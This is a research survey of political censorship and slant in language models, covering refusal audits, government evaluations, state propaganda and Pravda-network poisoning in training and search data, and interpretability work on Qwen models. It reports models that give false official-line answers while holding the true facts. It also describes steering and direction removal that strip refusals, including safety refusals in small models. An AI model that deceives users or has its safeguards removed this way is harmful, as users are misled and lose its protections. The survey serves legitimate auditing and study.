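A language model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary and classified it as describing the right person, describing somebody else or refusing. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, partly because most of the people are not sensitive subjects anywhere. Noels and colleagues divided the refusals into three types: error refusals, which are moderation errors from the service; canned refusals, which repeat an identical message across many questions; and generated refusals, which are all the others. They take error and canned refusals as signs of a filter, and generated refusals as a product of the model's training.

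| Models | Where they refused most | Main types of refusal reported |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT (Russia) | Questions in Russian, and people born in Russia; YandexGPT also in Spanish | Canned; YandexGPT also generated many |
| DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 (China) | People born in China; by language, Arabic | Errors from DeepSeek, generated refusals from Qwen |
| Wenxiaoyan, Baidu's chatbot (China) | No clear domestic pattern | A few canned |
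| Gemini with default safety filters (US) | People from the US and other developed countries | Errors |
| Mistral Large (France) | Questions in Arabic | Generated |
| Claude and GPT-4o (US) | Questions in Chinese | Generated |

The Russian models behaved much as one would expect of products built for a market with political controls. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT linked to a search page and said that many websites had information on the topic. Gemini's extra refusals came from adjustable filters on Google's service, so they are weak evidence of how a downloaded model would behave.

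The division by type is not fully reliable, because a model can also learn to repeat a fixed sentence. DeepSeek V2.5 answered a question about Liu Xiaobo with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and R1 gives the same sentence even without any DeepSeek filter. Some refusals also had nothing to do with politics. One of Gemini's only pointed out that two famous people are named Michael Collins, and some of the generated refusals came from models that did not recognize the person. This matters particularly for Mistral, whose refusals were mostly generated.

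Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted an omission when an answer left out something that at least 80% of the models describing that person mentioned, such as that the person had committed a certain type of crime. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude omitted the most, but they also wrote the shortest answers, and the study did not adjust for length. Most of the models were Western, so the consensus was mostly Western too. The sample for China was tiny, because the models agreed on a crime-related point for only nine of the 57 people born there.

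Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but its answers left out a lot. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a smaller test of Chinese chatbots, found a similar contrast. DeepSeek refused most often and most openly, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading.

### Scores from the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. Its report of September 30, 2025 compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The political part had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

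CAISI's main finding was that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Such a ratio can sound alarming even when both numbers are small. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives V3.1's scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored each model by the average share of the Party's talking points that its answers agreed with:

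Alignment score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer agrees with ÷ talking points tested for that question) × 100

For example, if a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, it scores 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It scored 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. These scores can't be compared with V3.1's because CAISI had added questions and talking points since September.

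CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, but by this definition a flat refusal should score zero because it expresses no agreement with any talking points. A model like BaiChuan, which refused 60% of Pan and Xu's questions, might therefore look nearly uncensored. The score measures R1's censorship better, since nearly all of its censored answers repeated official positions.

The US government has a stake in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This stake is most likely to affect which questions CAISI asks. CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's narratives, so a model that repeated Washington's positions word for word would lose no points.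 The scores therefore measure how closely models follow Beijing's line and can't establish which country's models are more politically neutral.

CAISI's interest in the outcome is a weaker reason to doubt the measurements themselves, since some of its findings favor Chinese models. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An independent source also supports its ranking of R1-0528. The China Media Project (2025) reports that data from the non-profit SpeechMap showed R1-0528 to be the most strictly controlled DeepSeek release up to then, with standard official responses to sensitive questions, particularly those about China.

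The government's evaluations of newer models do not test political narratives. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse. This is a missed opportunity, because CAISI ran both models from downloaded weights on its own servers, which would have excluded the developers' filters.

Kimi's scores differ much more between languages than the answers of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen did in an earlier test. *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave those three more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found that their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. It tested chatbots, whose filters can block a subject in any language, and it gives no rates to compare with CAISI's. It is safest to assess a model in every language its users will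 speak.

A model's answers can also differ between languages with no connection to China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit of six models on seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain this difference, and Russian-language training text is a likelier cause. By contrast, DeepSeek repeated an official Chinese position in a test described in an Estonian report. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, it added, unprompted, that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue".

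### Slant in American and European models

Models from other countries also behave differently depending on the political subject, but none of the American or European open-weight models in these studies refused political questions nearly as often as BaiChuan or DeepSeek.

The clearest measured case in American open-weight models involves party politics. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* tested models on requests for election disinformation and varied the persona they were told to adopt. Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, both open-weight, refused much more often when the persona was right-wing than when it was left-wing. So did Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is not open-weight. The requests were nearly identical apart from the persona, and nothing in the task called for the difference in refusals. A safe model would have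 refused both versions, so the imbalance may be an unintended result of safety training that associated right-wing personas with harmful content. These models are old, and their responses to disinformation requests are weak evidence of how a model answers ordinary political questions.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found the same tendency in commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions, and links it to state media in training data. No Chinese regulator dictated these models' answers, so part of the slant in Chinese models could also have come from training data, without any decision by the developer.

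The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) claims that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refuse to criticize authoritarian leaders such as Xi but readily criticize democratic ones. It attributes this behavior to training data and safety mechanisms. Because it is an AI-generated summary, it is weak evidence, but the claim is worth testing with matched questions about specific leaders.

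There is even less evidence about European models. Mistral Large refused more often than most Western models in the study of political figures, especially in Arabic, but Noels and colleagues did not find that it protected French politicians.

A model might follow its owner's views instead of a government's, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a possible example. Uren (2025) compares Grok with DeepSeek in the title of *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. In the best-known episode, in July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to UnHerd's *Grok's antisemitism lays bare the emptiness of AI ethics* (2025), this followed recent updates, and xAI removed the posts and said it was working to improve Grok's training.

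The July posts came from a hosted product, where xAI controls both the weights and the system prompt. A sudden change after an update could come from either, since a few new sentences in the system prompt can immediately change a chatbot's political answers. The posts are therefore evidence about xAI's service and do not show that an open-weight Grok model favors Musk's opinions. To test that, researchers would need to run published Grok weights with an empty system prompt and ask matched questions about Musk and other business leaders, then repeat the questions with xAI's prompt to measure its effect.

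## State propaganda in training data

American models slant towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese, though their developers may not have intended this. *State media control influences large language models*, by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, traces the slant to news that the Chinese government writes or selects. Newspapers and websites copy this news, web crawlers collect the copies, and AI companies train on them.

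### Government text in public corpora

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with the about 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

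They measured how many five-word sequences a page shares with a state-coordinated article. If neither text repeats itself, the measure is:

Similarity = sequences in both texts ÷ √(sequences in the page × sequences in the article)

A page counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or higher, so two texts of 400 sequences each would need to share at least 80. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements.

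About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, matched. Among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while the share for pages about soccer and the weather was near the average. The matching pages outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The ratio was 12 to 1 when the researchers used the same matching method to count pages with Wikipedia's text on any site.

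Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text. This result agrees fairly well with an earlier count. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media websites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another corpus derived from Common Crawl. That share is lower than 1.64% because it leaves out copies on other sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%.

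State media make up far more of the text in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues separate government-controlled outlets from independent public broadcasters. Multiplying their two percentages gives the share of all pages that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
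| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The outlets belong to many governments, so the Uyghur figure does not measure Beijing's text alone.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump in that share happened mostly because independent broadcasters opted out of web crawling. The effect on a model may be small, since state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

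### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

Finding text in a corpus does not show that it changes a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues tested for an effect. They took Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model that Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted news by topic and year, and a sample of other Chinese pages from CulturaX.

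Researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each version on the same English examples of how to answer questions. They then asked each version 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 model given only the English training.

Win rate = comparisons in which the new version's answer favors the Chinese government more ÷ all comparisons

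A win rate of 50% would mean no change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate for questions in Chinese was almost 80%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The other two sets raised it by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

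The matched articles make it hard to attribute the result to the topics of the news. But the win rate counts a slightly warmer phrase the same as a reversed verdict, so it does not measure how much the answers changed. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect, because the scripted news came at the end of pretraining and models tend to be influenced most by the data they are trained on last. Waight and colleagues call the result a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have reproduced how companies train their models. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

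The extra training on state propaganda also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. It affected English answers less. Commercial models trained on such text should therefore favor Beijing more in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English equivalent. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants could not tell which was which. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Comparisons by an LLM judge showed the same tendency in GPT-4o and two Claude models, including on questions that real users had asked.

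The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable to its government the answers in its language were, compared with answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. This correlation could have other causes, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The training experiment makes it more credible that state media in the training data causes the pattern, but nobody outside the companies can test this by removing state media from a commercial model's training data.

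None of this requires a plan to influence AI. The team writes in Good Authority that it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to shape models' answers, though it expects them to try.

### The Pravda network and two audits

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, may be an attempt to place propaganda in training data. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) studied it for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argue that it targets chatbots rather than human readers.

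NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Russian Pravda network had spread, according to Heise's *Poisoning training data*. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive reply in 18.2%, as The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports. Lawfare describes one case in which Mistral's chatbot cited a Pravda article for the false claim that a Ukrainian interpreter had fled to Bulgaria.

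Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
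|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Claims | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | Five questions from NewsGuard, five on obscure Pravda claims, three on widely debunked ones |
| Wording | Full set of prompts not released | A yes-or-no question, then a request for an explanation and links |
| False claim repeated or supported | 33.5% | 5% |

These failure rates come from different tests. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were missing from the second test, and a plain yes-or-no question makes it easy for a chatbot to say no. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and of counting some claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The fairest comparison would use only the five questions in both tests, and Alyukov and colleagues have released the data for their side. Neither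 percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda, because both teams started from claims they already knew to be false.

NewsGuard wanted to know how often chatbots repeat the network's stories. Alyukov and colleagues wanted to know why, and they contrast two explanations. In "LLM grooming", someone floods the web with false claims so that chatbots will absorb them. In a "data void", reliable sources have published so little on a subject that a chatbot uses whatever it can find.

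Their evidence for data voids is that Pravda links appeared only in answers to five questions, and in none of the answers to the three questions on widely debunked claims. The five questions covered subjects such as allegations of a weapons laboratory in Armenia and of a $46 million theft by a Ukrainian official. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and Grok-2 gave the other six. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim, although ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

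Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, but it never linked to a Pravda site. This is evidence against blaming Pravda for the errors. Gemini may have drawn its false answers from other websites or from its weights, or made them up.

The two explanations are compatible, however. Publishing a story that nobody else covers is an effective way to exploit a data void, whether or not the publisher planned it. Alyukov and colleagues think such a plan is unlikely because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover well. They accept that they cannot rule it out.

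### Live search or weights?

Both audits mainly concern live web search. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and Alyukov and colleagues left web search available and asked the chatbots for links. A chatbot that cites a recent article has usually just fetched it from the web. The operator can block the site without changing the model, and a person who runs the weights without a search tool will not receive the article.

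Search can still slant an otherwise neutral model's answers. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

Follow-ups from 2026 also tested chatbots with search. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, but its ten claims were not specific to Pravda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the comparable failure rate in the 2025 audit is about 52%,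 not 33.5%. Chatbots may have improved, but the NPR test also used different stories and a different set of chatbots.

NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack and colleagues that supports the data-void explanation. They found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

Whether Pravda's text has reached any model's weights is a separate question. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports 37 archived articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly crawl, but it could still matter on subjects that few others write about. Pravda's claims could also reach models indirectly through Wikipedia, a common source of training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network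 cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites.

DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model has no search tool, so an exact continuation has to come from its weights. It completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

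But the model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Being in the archive is evidently not enough for a text to be memorized, perhaps because Meta filters its data. The test revealed little about Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab nevertheless writes that such a concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models. Its evidence does not establish this, because a model that can recite an article when given the first sentence may not endorse the article's claims when a user asks about them.

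### Differences from post-training

Developers choose which subjects post-training covers, but a slant from training text depends on the language of the question and on what else people have written about the subject in that language. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot in consistent wording, and when the language is rare in training data and used mostly in one country.

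DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern poorly. In the same study, an LLM judge rated its answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. This is consistent with the other evidence that R1's slant comes largely from post-training.

Some developers of open-weight models also publish the base model, which is the model before post-training. Testers can then check the source of a slant more directly by putting the same questions to both versions. A slant that is already in the base model came from its training text.

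Someone may still have deliberately selected the training text. Chinese rules require developers to drop websites with too much prohibited content, while developers elsewhere can filter out state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language pages on certain topics. Its reasoning is that Russian law suppresses competing views, so an unfiltered crawl would mostly contain the state's position.

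Models can also behave differently from what their developers intended. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and three models derived from it, two adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. They asked about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English, without a system prompt. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina point to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompts. With only four models, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

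## How political censorship works inside Qwen and similar models

Anyone who downloads a model can record and change the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it, which isn't possible through a chat website. Researchers have used this access to study whether censored models recognize sensitive subjects and whether they hold facts that they leave out of their answers. Much of the work uses Alibaba's Qwen models, several of which are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

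A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights, each list contains 4,096 numbers. The activations depend on the text, but the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. To build one for political sensitivity, a researcher records the activations for some sensitive prompts and some harmless ones. An algorithm then chooses a coefficient *w* for each activation *h*, so that the weighted sum is high for the sensitive prompts and low for the harmless ones.

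Probe score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about the subject, but the model might not use that information when it answers.

To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answers. They usually subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for sensitive ones and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, *v*. The dot product *h* · *v* measures how much of that direction a set of activations contains, and the researcher can then take it out:

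New activations = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

Setting *α* to 1 removes the direction exactly. Setting it to 2 reverses the sign of the activations' component along the direction without changing its size, and higher values make the reversed component larger. A related technique called steering adds a fixed multiple of *v* to the activations, using a positive multiple to strengthen a behavior and a negative one to weaken it.

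### Recognizing a subject and acting on it

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that detecting a sensitive subject is separate from routing, the learned process that leads a model to answer plainly, refuse or give an official line. The study covers nine open-weight models, eight of them Chinese and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft.

The probes used 24 prompts on six sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Covid-19, and 24 controls on subjects unconnected with the Communist Party. They separated the two groups perfectly in every model, but that result means little because a probe with 4,096 coefficients can fit any labels on only 48 prompts. Probes that separated food from technology were also perfect, as were probes trained after Frank shuffled the labels.

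Frank therefore trained probes on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth. Accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models reported, and about 50% in a similar test with shuffled labels. The scores for the eight models come from each model's best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. Accuracy averaged over the middle and later layers was 78.8% for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini.

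The better test is also ambiguous, because all its sensitive prompts concerned Chinese politics and its controls did not. The probes may have learned to detect Chinese politics rather than anything to do with censorship. Microsoft's model did about as well as the Qwen models at its best layer. An auditor who finds that a model represents Tiananmen as a distinct kind of subject has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model censors it.

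Frank wrote 32 more prompts on eight subjects at four intensities: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Each subject has a Western parallel. Tiananmen is paired with Kent State, the Ohio university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Varying the intensity helps separate censorship from general caution. Some Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, but Phi-4-mini refused only the harsher prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping a dictator.

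GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, answered all 32 English prompts accurately and in detail. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its English answers show that it had the information, so the refusals depended on the language of the question.

The removal experiments are the main evidence that detection and routing are separate mechanisms, but this evidence is weaker than Frank's summary suggests. Frank reports that removing the political direction ended censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models: GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But human graders found 15 accurate answers out of 32 before the removal and 17 after it, and evasive answers fell only from six to four. These models refused few of the prompts even before the removal, so there was little censorship to remove.

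Qwen3-8B refused more often. When the political direction was removed, it stopped refusing but began describing the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% named a wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the subject together with the signal to censor it.

Another possible reason is that Frank's intervention was too strong. Every value of *α* in the Qwen3-8B experiment was at least 2, so the intervention reversed the political direction instead of just deleting it. The choice of prompts also mattered. Using a direction calculated from Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals on Tiananmen from about 100% to zero, but using one calculated from all eight subjects cut overall refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

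The comparison between models is better evidence for Frank's broader point. GLM-4 recognized the sensitive subjects and still gave mostly accurate answers about them in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-7B recognized them and gave mostly official answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar mismatch without examining activations. Chinese models refused requests that could help people organize collective action about 27 percentage points more often in English and 29 points more often in Chinese. The same models could identify which requests had that potential when asked to classify them instead of answering them. Yet they also refused 42% of anti-government requests with little potential for collective action.

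### Official answers that refusal counts miss

Frank gave the models 16 of the harsher prompts in Chinese and counted the refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Communist Party talking points).

| Model | Refusals out of 16 | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 3 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (distilled) | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4.33 |
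| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 5.00 |

Counting only refusals gives a nearly backwards ranking of these models, with GLM-4 among the most censored and the two Qwen3.5 models free of censorship. All of these models scored about 1 on the Western parallels, so the official tone was specific to China.

The judge's exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. In a related task, Gemini labeled 43 answers as evasive in the Party's favor, but a human grader agreed on only 14. Still, human graders classified 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda and 3% as accurate, which supports the overall result for that model.

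Frank also reads the table as showing that newer Qwen models are replacing refusals with official answers. This is possible, but sixteen prompts are too few to establish a trend. Refusals rose from one to four before falling to zero, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock statements that Gemini tagged as similar to refusals.

Another part of the study shows how misleading small samples can be. Frank screened 46 models through their APIs, got usable data from 38, and measured how much more often each censored the Chinese version of a question than the Western one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 points with eight pairs of prompts, but 9 points with 32 pairs. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74. Most American models had little or no gap, but Amazon's Nova had a 38-point gap, which Frank suggests may come from its training data.

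Researchers can sometimes find instructions that favor the official line in a model's reasoning trace. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes writing the start of a Qwen3 model's reasoning, as Rager and Bau did with R1. The model then listed instructions for its answer, including "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and a reminder to focus on China's achievements. These instructions match Qwen3's behavior, but a prompted trace does not establish what caused the answer.

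### Steering a model away from censorship

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) avoids this problem by using an LLM judge that also counts official-line answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. By that measure, Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model with 80 billion weights, refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. This figure is not comparable with the refusal counts in Frank's study, which exclude most official-line answers.

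García-Ferrero and colleagues calculated a direction in the model's activations from prompts that it refused and prompts that it answered, then subtracted a little of that direction in several layers while the model was writing. The refusal rate fell to 23.82%. They consider this a full removal of the censorship because some of the questions ask for help with illegal acts such as insurrection.

The harder test was whether the model would still refuse dangerous requests.

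| Model | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 4-billion-weight reasoning model | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4-billion-weight standard model | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while the small ones merge them. The large model's result comes from the best of eight set-ups they tried, and the others reduced its refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. Its score on an engineering exam also fell from 76.88% to 67.70%. Anyone who steers a model to remove political censorship should therefore retest its safety and its ordinary abilities.

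The researchers did not measure whether the new answers were true, so a fluent answer that confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, like those from Qwen3-8B, could have counted as a success.

Steering can also make a model refuse more often. García-Ferrero and colleagues raised the model's refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50% by adding the same direction, with little effect on ordinary requests. The test questions included one about whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing. A model's operator can therefore make it avoid political subjects without retraining it, and can later switch the effect off. By contrast, decensored versions such as R1-1776 have permanently altered weights.

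### Tracing refusals to parts of Qwen3-8B

Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looks for the components that turn recognition of a subject into a refusal. It concentrates on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

For each matched pair of sensitive and harmless prompts, Frank measured how likely the model was to respond to each prompt with the answer it gave to the harmless one. That answer was less likely after the sensitive prompt. Frank then swapped a single attention head's activations between the two prompts and measured how much the difference in likelihood changed.

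After narrowing the field with other tests, Frank tried ten heads this way. The best candidate was in layer 17. Replacing its activations on the sensitive prompt with those from the harmless prompt closed 1.13% of the gap, and the reverse swap had a 0.34% effect in the other direction. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random comparisons produced a result as large. Disabling the head also weakened the push towards refusal from five of the six later heads that Frank checked. Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate and the later ones amplifiers, and found a similar arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

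A head can change a likelihood by about 1% without controlling what a user sees. Frank tested this by giving Phi-4-mini 33 harmful requests. Human graders counted 33 refusals normally, 32 with the model's gate disabled, and 8 with ten heads across several layers disabled. Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests with a whole group of heads disabled. Refusal seems to depend on many components working together, so an auditor is unlikely to find a single component that controls it. Frank did not run the same tests of written answers with Qwen's gate disabled.

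The Qwen result also concerns a narrow part of the model's censorship. Qwen3-8B refused nine of the 120 political prompts, and eight of those were about Tiananmen. Changing the political direction more strongly reduced Tiananmen refusals from 100% to zero, which ties that direction to refusal. But Qwen more often gives the official line than refuses, and Frank treats the evidence on how the model chooses between kinds of answer as exploratory.

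### Testing for withheld knowledge

A model might answer falsely about Tiananmen because it doesn't know the facts, and the experiments on directions and heads do not settle how much it knows. Helena Casademunt, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues address this more directly in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. To compare methods of getting the truth out of a dishonest model, they used Chinese models that already gave false answers. Earlier researchers had trained models to lie for such tests.

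The researchers first needed a list of facts. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, and the researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten of them to tune their methods. For each of the other 90, GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, wrote 20 answers. The researchers split these into separate claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols used to remember Tiananmen, the list includes candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters built.

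To measure how many facts a model had learned, researchers asked it each question ten times. They counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-32B recovered 68.8% of the facts without any special technique, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of its false answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, recovered 26.5% before and 73.2% after training on honesty examples unrelated to China. Those examples contained none of the facts, so the facts must already have been in the model's weights.

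The table compares the methods by honesty score, a grade from 0 to 100 for how accurate and complete an answer is. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94 on the same questions.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| System prompt asking for the truth | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
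| Start of the answer written for it | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Truthfulness direction added | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
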